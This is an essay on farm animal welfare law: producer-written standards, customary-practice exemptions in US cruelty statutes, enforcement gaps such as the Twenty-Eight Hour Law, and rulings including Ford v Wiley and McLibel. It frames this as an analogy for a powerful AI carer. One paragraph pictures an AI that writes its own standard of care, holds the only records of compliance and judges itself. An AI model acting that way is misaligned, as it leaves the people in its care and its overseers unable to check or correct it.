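# Farm animal welfare standards written by producers, and what they suggest about care by a powerful AI

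## Who writes, checks and enforces farm animal welfare rules

Farm animal welfare law consists of the statutes, regulations and written standards that govern how people may house, handle, transport and kill animals for food and fibre. Its duties fall mainly on the keeper, the person or company that owns or controls the animals and is responsible for their care. The law usually starts from the principle that a keeper may use an animal for profit but may not treat it cruelly. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as cruel when the animal's whole life is part of a business.

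Most farm animals slaughtered in the United States are birds. Federally inspected plants slaughtered 9.69 billion chickens, 191 million turkeys and 24 million ducks in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Poultry Slaughter 2025 Summary* (2026). American plants killed 29.8 million cattle and 128 million pigs in the same year, according to department figures cited in RFD-TV's *USDA Reports Reduced Red Meat Output in 2025*. That is roughly 63 birds for every cow or pig. British farms hold more than one billion animals over a year.

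Farm animals cannot complain to an inspector or bring a case. The barrister Paul Fuller explains that in English law an animal remains property, and no guardian can sue on its behalf for cruelty or confinement. People therefore have to act for the animals by writing welfare standards, checking whether keepers meet them, and punishing those who don't.

### Writing, checking and punishing

Legislatures typically forbid cruelty in general terms and leave details such as cage size to an agriculture ministry, which may draft the rules itself or take them from a body that producers run. In 2008 Arizona's legislature gave the head of the state agriculture department power to set rules for larger egg farms, and within a year he had adopted the guidelines of United Egg Producers, the egg industry's trade association. Those guidelines allowed as little as 67 square inches of floor per hen, about 70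 percent of the area of a sheet of US letter paper, according to *Legal Protections for Animals on Farms*, a survey of American law by the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group.

Voters occasionally write rules too. In 2008 Californians passed Proposition 2, which required that hens and some other animals have room to lie down, turn around and fully extend their limbs. Campaigners believed that only cage-free housing could meet this requirement, but the state's food and agriculture department decided that 116 square inches per bird was enough. Officials who turn a phrase like "room to turn around" into a number are also writing the standard, and probably the part that matters most to the hens.

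A more mixed group does the checking. Government vets and food safety inspectors work at slaughter plants. In Britain, local authorities and the government's Animal and Plant Health Agency inspect farms. Private auditors visit farms that want to sell under a label or supply a particular retailer. In these visits, known as third-party audits, an outside body checks the business against a standard, and the business often pays for the audit. Arizona's rules required eggs sold in the state to carry either United Egg Producers' certification logo or an equivalent one, so the trade association that had written the standard also had a role in showing that farms met it. Many American farms get no official welfare inspections, and the Animal Welfare Institute says evidence of abuse is very hard to get without undercover investigators or employees who come forward.

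Police, prosecutors and courts handle cruelty cases, and prosecutors generally choose which ones to bring. England and Wales are unusual in that a charity, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), also brings prosecutions. Defra (2010), the UK's environment and farming ministry, counted 896 people convicted in 2009 of causing unnecessary suffering, and put the RSPCA's success rate at over 98 percent. The law also protects pets, so these figures are weak evidence about farms. Regulators can also punish without a trial. SARE's *Farmers Legal Guide to Humane Handling* counts 74 enforcement actions over humane handling published between June 2023 and July 2024 by the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the branch of USDA that inspects slaughter plants. Most of the recent actions were against small plants and led to suspensions. Private certifiers have a milder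 sanction, withdrawing their label.

A law can fail because no one performs one of these functions. Congress passed the Twenty-Eight Hour Law in 1873 to stop carriers from confining animals for more than 28 consecutive hours on interstate journeys without unloading them for food, water and rest. GAO's *Animal Transport* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the law has been enforced. Animals originally travelled by rail, and officials could look down into the shipments from raised platforms in the stockyards. By the 1970s most animals travelled by truck, and trucks don't pass through common yards. The Department of Justice can still sue for penalties, but USDA says it lacks the authority to demand documents showing how long a journey took, and the Department of Transportation sees its job as road safety. From 2013 through 2025 USDA opened 23 investigations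 and referred one case to the Department of Justice, which took no action. The maximum penalty was $1,055 as of April 2026, and the Supreme Court has read it as applying per shipment, regardless of the number of animals.

This can't all be blamed on livestock producers. Much of it is neglect by Congress, which since 1873 has changed the penalties only to adjust them for inflation. But in every budget since fiscal year 2018, Congress has also barred the Department of Transportation from spending money to require livestock hauliers to use electronic logging devices, which could have supplied some of the missing evidence.

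### Four layers of rules

The rules themselves come in layers, which grow more detailed and, as a rule, less binding as one moves away from the statute.

The most basic legal protection is the cruelty statute, a general law that makes it an offence to cause an animal unnecessary suffering. Every American state has one, but most include a customary-practice exemption, which excludes common farming practices or provides a defence for them. The main statute in England and Wales is the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which covers vertebrates other than those living in the wild, according to the official notes in Defra's *Animal Welfare Act 2006* (2006). It makes it an offence to cause unnecessary suffering and a separate offence to fail to take reasonable steps to meet an animal's needs. The second offence is important on farms because an inspector can act on it before an animal is visibly in pain.

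A-LAW's *One Billion Crimes* (2024), an article by British animal lawyers, describes the offences in the 2006 Act as a skeleton that ministers may flesh out with regulations for particular species. A regulation can set a number, such as a minimum area per bird, and a keeper who provides less has broken the law even if no one can prove that a particular bird suffered.

A code of practice is a detailed written standard for keeping one species. Depending on the country, it may be voluntary, serve as evidence in court, or be legally binding. In England, failing to follow an official code is not in itself an offence, but a prosecutor can cite the failure as evidence of guilt, and a keeper can cite compliance as evidence of innocence.

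The outermost layer is the private label or retailer's standard, which binds a farm by contract. It can ask for more than the law does, and legislators sometimes borrow from it. They don't always borrow the whole. In 2011 Oregon required egg farms to move towards the cage standard of the American Humane Association, a private certifier whose rules included floor space, perches, a nest box and a mat for scratching. The regulations that followed asked only that new cages offer, or be convertible to offer, a certain floor area and height. Perches and scratching mats had dropped out on the way from the label to the regulation. (Oregon replaced the scheme with a cage-free law in 2019.)

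### What makes suffering "unnecessary"

A cruelty statute does not forbid suffering. It forbids suffering that is unnecessary, and that adjective carries most of the legal weight.

The 2006 Act counts mental as well as physical suffering. It contains no definition of "unnecessary", as a barrister's guide, *Animal Welfare Act 2006 defences and offences*, points out, and instead gives courts a list of considerations:

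- whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering;
- whether the conduct complied with relevant legislation, a licence or a code of practice;
- whether it had a legitimate purpose, such as benefiting the animal or protecting people or property;
- whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose;
- whether the conduct was competent and humane in all the circumstances.

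When a court decides whether an animal's suffering was necessary, it weighs the animal's pain against a human purpose, even before anyone pleads an exemption for farming. If a police horse suffers while officers use it to control a riot, a court may well find the suffering necessary because the purpose is to protect people. If a hen's housing injures her feet, the court has to consider more than the amount of pain. It has to ask what the housing is for, and egg production is an accepted purpose. It has to ask whether the keeper could reasonably have done otherwise, taking into account the cost of the alternative. It also has to ask whether the injury is out of proportion to the purpose, when people get the benefit and the hen bears the harm.

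Some weighing of this kind is hard to avoid. A complete ban on causing pain would rule out surgery and vaccination, and a society that permits livestock farming has accepted that some animals will suffer for human ends. The keeper can still fail the test on any of the five considerations. For example, a keeper who leaves a lame cow untreated has no purpose to weigh against the cow's suffering.

A court would not normally find an offence if suffering follows inevitably from obeying a regulation or a code, so the people who draft the code help to decide which suffering is necessary. The duty to meet an animal's needs is similarly open to influence, since it applies only "to the extent required by good practice", a phrase A-LAW quotes from the Act. Good practice could mean whatever competent farmers generally do, in which case farmers set their own legal duty, or it could mean what the evidence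 on the animals' needs supports, in which case the duty can require more than common practice.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law governing how farmers treat animals on the farm. Three federal statutes seem relevant, but none regulates that treatment in general.

The Animal Welfare Act sets standards for animals in laboratories, exhibitions and the pet trade. Its definition of "animal", as printed in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, excludes livestock and poultry that people use or intend to use for food or fibre. The exclusion depends on how the animal is used, not on its species, so a pig in a medical laboratory can have protections that a pig on a farm lacks.

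The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act applies only at slaughter, and USDA does not apply it to birds. In *Treatment of Live Poultry Before Slaughter* (2005), USDA's inspection agency, FSIS, explained that plants must handle birds in line with "good commercial practices" under a food safety statute, the Poultry Products Inspection Act. Rough handling bruises birds or kills them before slaughter, and inspectors must condemn any bird that died other than by slaughter. This requirement does protect birds, but only from suffering that would spoil the meat. The agency also referred plants to the welfare guidelines of the National Chicken Council, the chicken industry's trade association. Mercy For Animals (2020), a campaign group, petitioned the agency to change its position, arguing that the agency itself had refused to include birds and that its reading of the law was implausible.

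Coverage under the Twenty-Eight Hour Law is similarly uncertain. Mercy For Animals' *Transport Backgrounder* (2023) lists cows, pigs, sheep, mules and horses as covered. But the current text refers only to "animals", and GAO found that neither Congress nor the courts have settled which animals that means. USDA's 23 investigations involved cattle, pigs, horses and bison.

Based on 2025 slaughter figures, about 98 percent of the land animals that Americans raise for food have no federal welfare statute of their own at any stage of life. Recent policy has done little to change this. Scott-Reid (2026), in *Trump’s ‘New Era of Animal Welfare’ Excludes Almost All Farm Animals*, reports that the Trump administration's welfare agenda protects some animals but excludes nearly all of those on farms. Their remaining protection comes from state law, through the cruelty statutes, which have exemptions,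 and, in a minority of states, bans on particular kinds of cage or crate.

### Britain, the European Union and Canada

The EU's treaties require the Union and its member states to pay full regard to the welfare of animals as sentient beings, and EU directives set minimum rules for farming calves, pigs, laying hens and meat chickens. Member states enforce these rules. EU transport rules, for example, limit pigs' journeys to 24 hours with continuous access to water and bar unfit animals from travelling, but each government chooses its own sanctions, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

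The UK kept most of this framework after leaving the Union. Parliament added the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which created a committee to report on whether ministers have had due regard to animal welfare when making policy. Ministers must answer each report within three months but need not follow its recommendations, and Fuller calls the reform "practically modest". Edie Bowles, director of the legal charity the Animal Law Foundation, argues in The Ecologist's *Animal rights and legal wrongs* that the central flaw is that local authorities have powers to enforce welfare law on farms but no duty to do so. She adds that few farms are ever inspected. Bowles is a campaigner, but the distinction between a power and a duty is a legal one, and it means that a council short of money can lawfully choose not to enforce the law.

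Canada relies more heavily on codes. Provincial statutes forbid keepers to cause or permit distress, and several use national codes of practice, which producers help write, to define acceptable conduct. Federal law governs transport and, unlike American transport law, covers birds, though it allows turkeys to go 36 hours without feed, water or rest.

In all of these systems, the keepers have a good deal of influence over the standard, and sometimes over the checking, but they share the writing, checking and enforcing with others. A legislature can overrule a trade association, and a charity can take a farmer to court. The later part of the argument is about what happens to those in care when the stronger party performs all three functions itself. Here, a custodian is anyone who controls the living conditions of others who cannot easily leave, and a ward is an animal or person in a custodian's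 care. An AI carer is an AI system, or a group of them, that is responsible for people's welfare and has more power over their conditions than they do. It might write the standard of good care, collect the only records of whether it had met that standard, and decide what should happen if it had not.

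## Laws that exempt customary farming practices

In a cruelty case, the court normally decides whether the animal's suffering was necessary. Most American states have settled that question in advance for ordinary farming by exempting customary practices from their cruelty statutes. The exemption is a kind of safe harbour, a rule that treats conduct as lawful, regardless of whether it causes harm, if it meets a stated condition, which here is that other farmers do the same thing.

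A safe harbour can set a fixed limit instead of deferring to custom. *Beyond the Law*, a lawyer's survey of American farm animal law (Wolfson, 1996), describes a Pennsylvania statute of the 1990s that declared it not cruel to carry live poultry in crates holding up to fifteen pounds of bird, or about four birds, per cubic foot. Legislators chose that limit and it stays the same until they change it, whereas a limit set by custom changes whenever farmers change what they do.

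### What an exemption does to a prosecution

Suppose a farmer castrates piglets without pain relief, which Wolfson lists among the customary practices of American pig farming. In a state with no exemption, a prosecutor would have to prove that a piglet is an animal under the statute, that the farmer cut it, that the cutting caused suffering, that the suffering was unnecessary, and that the farmer had the required state of mind. State of mind can be hard to prove. When Wolfson wrote, nearly half the states punished cruelty only if the defendant acted "willfully", "maliciously" or "cruelly". But much of the trial would probably concern necessity. A vet could describe how much castration hurts and what an anaesthetic costs. The farmer could reply that uncastrated boars fight and that their meat can smell, and the jury would weigh the farmer's reasons against the vet's evidence.

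Under an exemption, the jury decides whether pig farmers commonly do what the defendant did, instead of whether the suffering was necessary. Farmers, agricultural advisers and trade associations are best able to answer that question, and a vet's testimony about pain becomes irrelevant. The prosecutor could prove that the piglets were in agony, that cheap pain relief was in the barn and that the farmer knew both things, and would still lose if most farms do the same.

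The wording of the exemption determines who has to prove that a practice is customary. If custom is part of the definition of the offence, the prosecution generally has to show that the practice was not customary. If the clause is a defence, the farmer normally has to offer some evidence of custom first, and states differ on who carries the burden after that. The burden hardly matters for the most widespread practices, because nobody disputes that they are customary. Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, estimates in its 2025 study *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* that American farmers castrate about 97 percent of male beef cattle, typically without pain relief.

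The burden of proof matters more when a practice is spreading or dying out. Wolfson describes dairies that sent day-old calves away before they could walk, so handlers threw or dragged them. This practice was gaining acceptance in some parts of the country. He also describes the dragging of crippled cows, which some farming communities accepted and most good producers condemned. To decide whether an exemption covered either practice, a court would have to determine how many farmers must follow a practice for it to be customary, and whether to count them by county, state or nation.

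According to the Animal Welfare Institute, most state codes protect farm animals only from treatment that no responsible farmer would defend, such as kicking animals too sick to stand. Prosecutors have won such cases even in Iowa, where the exemptions are among the broadest in the country. They brought 22 charges there after an undercover investigator recorded workers beating pigs with metal rods, and five of the six employees pleaded guilty. After a 1998 investigation at a North Carolina pig breeding operation, a grand jury indicted three workers and a manager. The three workers were found guilty, and one served five months in jail. The Institute adds that managers usually escape punishment. A company that keeps a sow in a stall too narrow to turn around in, however, commits no offence unless the state has banned the stall by name.

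In the Canadian case R. v. Van Dongen (2004), heavily soiled cattle bedding did not lead to a conviction, although similar conditions for dogs and cats have. A rule that defers to farming custom would produce this result. The court would have to decide whether the bedding was worse than ordinary farm management allows, and some dung in a cattle barn is ordinary. For a dog, it would only have to consider how the filth affected the animal. The comparison is loose, though, because cattle and cats need different bedding, the evidence differs from case to case, and a single acquittal can depend on the quality of the witnesses. The American comparison is closer because the act is the same. In states where a farmer may castrate a pig without anaesthetic, someone who did this to a dog could face a cruelty charge.

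### How the statutes are worded

The Animal Welfare Institute counts 37 states that exempt common or recognised husbandry practices. The clauses vary a good deal, including in how much they leave for a court to decide.

South Dakota's exemption is about as broad as such a clause can be. The text in Counsel Stack's *Exemptions from chapters* (2026), a page from a legal database, exempts "any usual and customary practice" in producing food, feed or fibre, "including all aspects of the livestock industry". The same section refers to animals under the "direct and proper care" of a licensed vet, but it doesn't require a farmer's practice to be proper, only usual and customary. Pennsylvania's exemption for "normal farming operations" has much the same effect.

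*Cruelty for Me but Not for Thee* (2026), an article from Vermont Law School's environmental law journal, explains that Vermont makes it a crime to tether or restrain livestock in a way that is "inhumane or is detrimental to its welfare". The statute exempts "livestock and poultry husbandry practices", but the legislature's definition of that term doesn't cover everything farmers usually do. Farmers lose the exemption if they don't take reasonable steps to reduce the animals' pain and suffering.

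The article applies this to tie stalls, in which dairy cows stand tethered, often for long periods. Tie stalls are an established convention, so South Dakota would probably exempt them without further inquiry. In Vermont the state could still try to show that the farmer had done too little to reduce the harm. The article argues that anything short of replacing the stalls with free housing would probably count as unreasonable. That seems optimistic, since a court could easily accept a cheaper measure such as regular time outdoors. Even then the farmer would need evidence of concrete steps, so the court would consider the cow's suffering and the available alternatives.

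Conditions don't always have this effect. According to Wolfson, Oregon's cruelty law did not apply to the transport of livestock, or to commercially grown poultry, unless there had been "gross negligence". The law could therefore apply to a grossly negligent poultry farmer, but not to one who carefully ran a system that hurt every bird in it.

Some states exempt a whole industry or species, whether or not the practices involved are customary. North Carolina exempts "lawful activities" conducted for the "production of livestock, poultry, or aquatic species", so a farmer there does not have to show that a practice is common. Iowa leaves livestock out of its general definition of "animal", and Delaware leaves out fish. The Animal Welfare Institute lists six states whose cruelty statutes omit some or all farm species. Prosecutors cannot use these statutes in cases involving an omitted species,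 because the law does not count it as an animal. Iowa has a separate statute on injuries to livestock, but it makes customary husbandry the accepted standard of welfare.

Eleven states also exempt whatever other laws allow. Alabama, for example, excludes conduct "otherwise permitted under the agricultural or animal husbandry laws". Sometimes such a clause only keeps a state's laws consistent with each other. But if an agriculture department adopts a trade association's guidelines as regulations, as Arizona's did for eggs, the clause can exempt whatever those guidelines allow from the criminal cruelty law.

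The figure of 37 therefore includes statutes that work quite differently, such as Vermont's and South Dakota's. It is also probably a minimum, and Faunalytics gives the total as "at least 37". The Institute names six states with no exemption for custom, for species or for conduct that other laws permit: California, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Mississippi, New York and Oklahoma. Louisiana, Nevada and Rhode Island are not among those six or on any of the lists of states with exemptions.

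### How the exemptions spread

The first American cruelty laws protected farm animals. Maine's 1821 law, the earliest state cruelty statute that Wolfson could trace, protected only horses and cattle from being "cruelly beat". New York's 1829 law covered horses, oxen, cattle and sheep that belonged to someone else. Dogs had so little standing that some legislatures barred owners from seeking redress when someone harmed their dogs. By the 1990s the positions had more or less reversed, and dogs had more legal protection than farm animals.

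Wolfson counted 28 states with customary-practice exemptions in 1996. Seventeen had amended their statutes within the previous ten years, including four (Idaho, Iowa, Michigan and Wyoming) in the last year. These amendments turned a minority of states with exemptions into a majority. If the Animal Welfare Institute used a similar test for its count, another nine states have added exemptions since.

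Industrial farming is older than most of these clauses. *Large-Scale Farmed Animal Abuse and Neglect*, a law journal article, traces intensive confinement and mechanised handling to the decades after the Second World War. So in most states, farmers used these methods for years while the general cruelty statute still applied to them, at least on paper.

Wolfson takes the amendments as a sign that existing methods might have been illegal, since legislatures would not otherwise have needed to protect them. The amendments do suggest this, but legislatures also pass laws to remove doubt. A farm lobby that was confident of winning any cruelty case could still want to avoid the cost of fighting one. The burst of amendments shows fairly clearly that someone thought the risk worth removing, but it is weaker evidence that courts would have convicted farmers.

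The motive is easier to see in a recent British case. Transport rules that the UK inherited from the EU forbade lifting animals by the legs, but catching crews on commercial farms routinely lifted chickens that way. *From sentient to silenced* (2026), a Justice Gap article from the campaigning charity the Animal Law Foundation, describes how the government responded by amending the rules to exclude chickens and turkeys. The stated reason was that carrying birds upright would be disruptive, costly or impractical at scale. The charity opposed the change and its account is partisan, but the events it describes are hard to read as a mere clarification of the law.

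Still, ministers had to make that change openly and give a reason, and opponents could identify the decision and criticize it. If South Dakota farmers adopt a new way of catching chickens, the method can become lawful under the state's cruelty statute without any official deciding that it should.

The original purpose of cruelty law may also help explain why legislators saw so little wrong with exemptions. Many nineteenth-century lawyers were uneasy about punishing people solely for an animal's sake, and they justified the statutes as protection for human morals. In 1887 the highest court in Massachusetts called cruelty an offence against "public morals", which barbarous acts tend to corrupt. Wolfson notes that French law, on the same reasoning, made cruelty a crime only when it happened in public. Someone who thinks of cruelty this way will worry much more about a carter flogging a horse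 in the street than about a routine procedure in a closed shed.

### The circularity argument

The most common objection to the exemptions is that they let an industry write its own criminal law. It runs as follows:

1. Farmers choose how to house and handle animals, and they choose largely on grounds of cost and output.
2. Once enough farmers have adopted a practice, it is customary.
3. A customary practice is lawful, however much suffering it causes.
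4. So farmers, acting together, decide which of their practices are lawful.

In *Customary Cruelty in the Farm Industry*, lawyers at the Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaign group, say that legislators have in effect let the industry police itself. Wolfson and Mariann Sullivan put it more sharply in their essay "Foxes in the Hen House", in a passage quoted in *Most Animal Cruelty Is Legal on the Farm* (2022): "The industry alone defines the criminality of its own conduct."

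The argument largely holds under a clause like South Dakota's, but its conclusion is about farmers as a group. The exemption does not protect an individual farmer who treats animals worse than the neighbours do, so it still holds each farmer to roughly the standard of ordinary commercial practice.

The first farmer to install a harsher kind of cage cannot claim that it is customary, so a prosecutor could in principle bring a case before other farmers copy it. The cage becomes customary, and so exempt, only if no prosecutor does. Wolfson's warning that farmers can develop new practices "without fear of sanction" therefore depends on weak enforcement as well as on the wording of the statute.

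Even where the law exempts customary farming practices, a legislature can ban one by name. Oregon has such an exemption, but in 2007 it became the first state whose legislature restricted gestation crates. The law made it illegal to keep a pregnant sow for more than 12 hours a day in a space where she could not turn around. It was probably easier to pass because Oregon had only about 4,000 breeding sows. In Congress, a 1989 bill against small veal crates never reached a vote of the full House, and a 2008 bill to prohibit cruelty to farm animals attracted six cosponsors. The Animal Agriculture Alliance, an industry body, reports that several states have introduced amendments to stop new legislation from interfering with farming practices. If those amendments passed and courts enforced them, legislators would lose much of their power to ban customary practices.

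The third step also depends on the wording. Some statutes protect "commonly accepted" practices but don't always say who must accept them. Faunalytics surveyed American adults to see what would follow if the test were acceptance by the public. Between 71 and 85 percent found each standard practice it described unacceptable, and 7 to 16 percent found each acceptable. Cages for laying hens drew the most objections, at 85 percent, followed by gestation crates and the killing of male chicks in macerators, both at 84 percent. Majorities of every group it examined, including Republicans and men, also found the practices unacceptable. Faunalytics recommends that lawyers use these results in states with ambiguous wording and gives Nebraska as an example.

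A court may not be persuaded, because Nebraska's clause concerns animal husbandry practices, and an accepted practice in a trade is most naturally read as one that the trade accepts. The survey also has weaknesses. Faunalytics designed it to support litigation and took advice on the questions from advocates, including the group Legal Impact for Chickens, and people who condemn cages in a survey may still buy eggs from caged hens. The results better support the more modest claim that what farmers regard as normal is a poor guide to what the public would tolerate, so it matters a great deal which standard the law adopts.

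### The case for exemptions

Legal certainty is probably the best argument for an exemption. "Unnecessary suffering" is a vague basis for a prison sentence, and a farmer has to decide how to house animals years before any jury rules on it. Without an exemption, one verdict in one county could imply that nearly every cattle rancher in the state was a criminal. People should be able to find out what the criminal law forbids before they act, and one way is to look at what reputable farmers do. This argument supports having a clear rule, but the rule doesn't have to be based on custom. A list of permitted procedures, or a number like Pennsylvania's fifteen pounds per cubic foot, would be clearer, and legislators would be accountable for it.

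Another argument for these exemptions is that jurors who have never worked with pigs lack the expertise to judge farming practices. They may mistake an ugly procedure for a cruel one, or overlook the injuries it prevents. The veterinarians Bill Hollis and Aaron Lower make a related argument in AgriNews' *Animal welfare deserves science, not a patchwork of state laws* (2026), that science should drive animal welfare, though they are criticising state legislation rather than defending cruelty exemptions. But custom is not the same as expertise. Farmers may adopt a practice because it is good for animals or because it saves labour, and a clause like South Dakota's protects it either way. New Jersey tried to tie its exemption to expertise by protecting techniques commonly taught in veterinary schools and agricultural colleges, until a court found the definition too broad.

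Farmers also fear that prosecutors and campaigners who object to all livestock farming would use cruelty statutes to attack it. Few local prosecutors fit this description. *Factory Farming & the Fight for Enforcement* (Craig, Paxton and Dunn, 2025), a conference presentation, lists local attitudes to farm animals among the obstacles to bringing cases at all. The fear has more basis where private groups can sue. North Carolina allows any interested person to bring a civil cruelty suit, even someone with no ownership rights in the animal, and the court may give the animal to a successful plaintiff. Without the state's exemption for customary farming practices, an organisation opposed to all meat production could sue one farm after another.

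The exemptions are one of several legal protections for agriculture. Every state has a right-to-farm law, which protects farmers who use accepted and standard practices from nuisance suits, usually brought by neighbours over problems such as smell and noise. Sentient Media, an outlet critical of the industry, adds that agriculture gets special treatment under environmental and worker safety law, and calls the result a subsidy to giant corporations. Farm groups would more likely defend this treatment on the grounds that food production is essential and unusually exposed to complaints. On either account, legislators often give agriculture special treatment, so exempting farmers from cruelty law does not show that they were especially indifferent to animals.

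Courts also consider custom in other areas of law, and often judge a doctor's care against the usual practice of other doctors. But they have long been wary of letting an industry's habits settle whether it took enough care. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tugs did not yet generally carry them. The judges treated custom as evidence but made the final decision themselves. A cruelty statute could treat farming custom the same way, and English law comes close to this in its use of official codes. Edie Bowles of the Animal Law Foundation writes in The Ecologist's *Time to act on animal welfare* that a practice is not legal just because it is common, though she complains that the authorities have read "unnecessary" too loosely.

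The arguments for exemptions are reasonable grounds for giving farmers clear rules and listening to people who know animals. They do little to justify a clause that exempts a customary practice even when it is proven to cause severe and avoidable suffering.

### Exemptions or weak enforcement?

Wolfson considered the exemptions the most important obstacle to protecting farm animals. Leahy (2023), who directs the advocacy group Animal Outlook, argues instead that American cruelty statutes exclude farm animals in practice largely because of poor enforcement and poor access to enforcement, and less because of flaws in their drafting.

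California and New York are among the six states without exemptions, but there is little sign that either stands out for prosecutions over cages, crates and mutilations. This is rough evidence that the wording of the statutes is not the main problem. Californian campaigners got the legislature to ban the force-feeding of ducks and geese in 2004, and took hen cages and sow crates to the voters in 2008. They would have had less need of new laws if prosecutors had been using the existing cruelty law. For New York, Wolfson quotes a court that found the "reluctance or inability" of the local cruelty society to act raised serious questions about how the state handled large-scale cruelty to farm animals.

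Confinement farming spread while most states still had no exemption, and prosecutors didn't stop it. Wolfson himself says that enforcement mostly involved dogs, cats and horses. Public prosecutors had more pressing cases involving people, and police could not enter a farm without evidence to justify a warrant.

But an exemption also makes enforcement harder. To get a warrant, an officer needs probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime. If a practice is exempt, a photograph of it is not evidence of a crime, however bad it looks, so the officer can't use it to get a warrant. Some of what looks like weak enforcement may therefore be a result of the exemption. Better enforcement also wouldn't stop a practice that the statute permits. In South Dakota, for example, hiring more inspectors would not make it possible to bring a cruelty charge over a customary method of castration.

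Repealing the exemptions alone might achieve less than supporters hope, because cruelty laws would still ban only "unnecessary" suffering. Craig and colleagues call such qualifiers "implicit exemptions". A court that accepts cheap food as a sufficient reason for suffering can acquit a farmer without any special clause for farming. Leahy's explanation fits beatings and neglect best, since those are already crimes and mostly go undetected. Wolfson's explanation is better for routine confinement and mutilation in a state with a broad exemption.

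Some lawyers think existing statutes reach further than prosecutors have assumed. According to the Vermont article, a lack of legal authority does not fully explain the state's inaction. Gustin's *New Paper Challenges Cruelty Exemptions for Food-Producing Animals* (2026) reports on a lawyer's argument that could allow prosecutors to charge cruelty that the law has treated as accepted practice. If the argument succeeded, it would support Leahy's view that the statutes are more usable than their record suggests, but it would also confirm that the exemptions are a barrier worth challenging. Harvard Magazine's *This Harvard-Trained Lawyer Fights for the Rights of Chickens* profiles Alene Anello, the founder of Legal Impact for Chickens, who wants to apply cruelty laws to birds raised for meat.

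Others attack the exemptions themselves. *Broad Exemptions in Animal-Cruelty Statutes Unconstitutionally Deny Equal Protection of the Law* (Reppy, 2007) examines the nine situations in which North Carolina law ruled out a cruelty prosecution and argues that such broad exemptions violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. This argument is hard to win because American courts usually uphold economic distinctions if the legislature had any rational basis for them. In Canada, the campaign group Animal Justice went to court over a British Columbia regulation in November 2026. *Animal Justice Takes BC to Court for Undermining Animal Cruelty Laws* (Guttman, 2026) says the regulation undermines the province's cruelty laws.

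## Court rulings on whether a common practice can be cruel

A judge can apply at least three tests to decide whether a farming practice is cruel. Under a custom test, the judge asks whether other farmers do the same thing. Under a reasonableness test, the judge asks whether a sensible and competent farmer would do it, given the available evidence and the cost of the alternatives. Under a proportionality test, the judge asks whether the purpose of the practice justifies the suffering it causes.

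A practice can pass one of these tests and fail another. A whole trade may use a method that a careful newcomer would reject, and a careful farmer may have a sound commercial reason for a method that hurts animals far more than it benefits anyone. Courts in England, Israel and New Jersey have all refused to treat custom as decisive where the law left them free to do so, but they have disagreed about what test to use instead.

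### Ford v Wiley and the price of a bullock

In the English case of Ford v Wiley (1889), a farmer had his bullocks' horns sawn off close to the head, causing them severe pain. He did this for ordinary commercial reasons. Hornless cattle were less likely to gore each other, more of them fit in a yard, and they sold for more. The magistrates acquitted him, and the prosecutor appealed.

Dehorning was common in some districts, and a Scottish court and an Irish court had recently accepted it. The two English appeal judges, Lord Coleridge and Mr Justice Hawkins, still held that the farmer had committed an offence. Lord Coleridge said farmers did not need to get forty shillings more for an animal, or to pack a few more into a yard or a railway truck. Hawkins gave the more general rule that the suffering must be reasonably proportionate to the useful end the farmer has in view. The farmer's honest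 belief that the law allowed the operation was no defence.

Both judges weighed profit against the animals' pain, and in this case they found the profit too small to justify it. The court did not suggest that farmers should stop castrating animals, which they did largely for profit. English courts now apply much the same reasoning under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, considering, among other things, whether the suffering was proportionate to its purpose.

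But many English farmers in 1889 kept horned cattle without sawing off their horns, so the judges could see that a conviction would not end farming. The case is weaker evidence of how a court would rule on a practice that nearly the whole industry had adopted.

### McLibel: ordinary farming on trial

The McLibel case tested practices of that kind, though only because McDonald's sued for libel. In 1990 the company issued writs against five members of a small campaign group over a leaflet that accused it of, among other things, the "torture and murder" of animals. Three apologised, but Helen Steel and David Morris refused and defended themselves in a 313-day trial. English libel law required them to prove that the leaflet's claims were true, so Mr Justice Bell had to decide whether the company's suppliers treated animals cruelly.

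Wolfson (1999) explains in *McLibel* that this court had to decide whether a reasonable person would call a practice cruel, whereas a criminal court decides whether it meets the statutory definition of cruelty. The defendants did not need to persuade a prosecutor to act, and no exemption could stop the judge from hearing the evidence.

In *Justice Bell's Verdict*, Bell (1997) rejected three simple definitions of cruelty. He held that stress or passing pain was not always cruel, because ordinary people tolerate some of it when farmers handle and transport animals. He also rejected the idea that a practice was acceptable because it was the norm in modern farming. That rule would let the food industry, which had economic motives as well as concern for animals, decide what counted as cruel. He considered the government's codes, which set minimum areas for caged hens, useful measures of welfare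 but not decisive, because he had to judge cruelty for himself on the evidence.

Bell's own test was whether a practice was deliberate and whether it caused suffering intense and prolonged enough to be called cruel. He drew partly on testimony from Neville Gregory, an animal welfare scientist, that the extent of suffering depends on its intensity, its duration and the number of animals affected. Bell thought that how common a practice was might also show whether the suffering was inflicted deliberately. This nearly reverses the logic of an American customary-practice exemption, which makes a way of confining hens lawful if thousands of farms use it. For Bell, such widespread use could be evidence that the confinement was deliberate.

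Bell's summary, *Chief Justice Bell's Verdict* (1997), gives his findings on each charge. "Broilers" are chickens reared for meat.

| Practice | Finding |
|---|---|
| Keeping laying hens in battery cages for life | Cruel, because of the severe restriction of movement |
| Crowding broilers in their last few days | Cruel, for the same reason |
| Keeping some British sows in stalls for almost their whole lives | Cruel, for the same reason |
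| Cutting the throats of chickens that are still conscious | Cruel; the proportion was very small but the number of birds was large |
| Underfeeding the broilers' parent birds, which farmers had bred for appetite | Cruel |
| Calcium deficiency that weakens caged hens' bones, and leg problems in broilers bred for weight | Cruel |
| Rough handling of broilers, and electric shocks before stunning | Cruel |
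| Keeping hens, broilers or sows without open air or sunshine | Not cruel in itself |
| Keeping pigs indoors | Not cruel, on the evidence about their living conditions |
| Letting cattle watch the animal ahead of them die, so that they become frantic | Not proven |

Bell accepted some unnatural conditions in modern farming, including a life indoors, but condemned keeping animals with almost no room to move.

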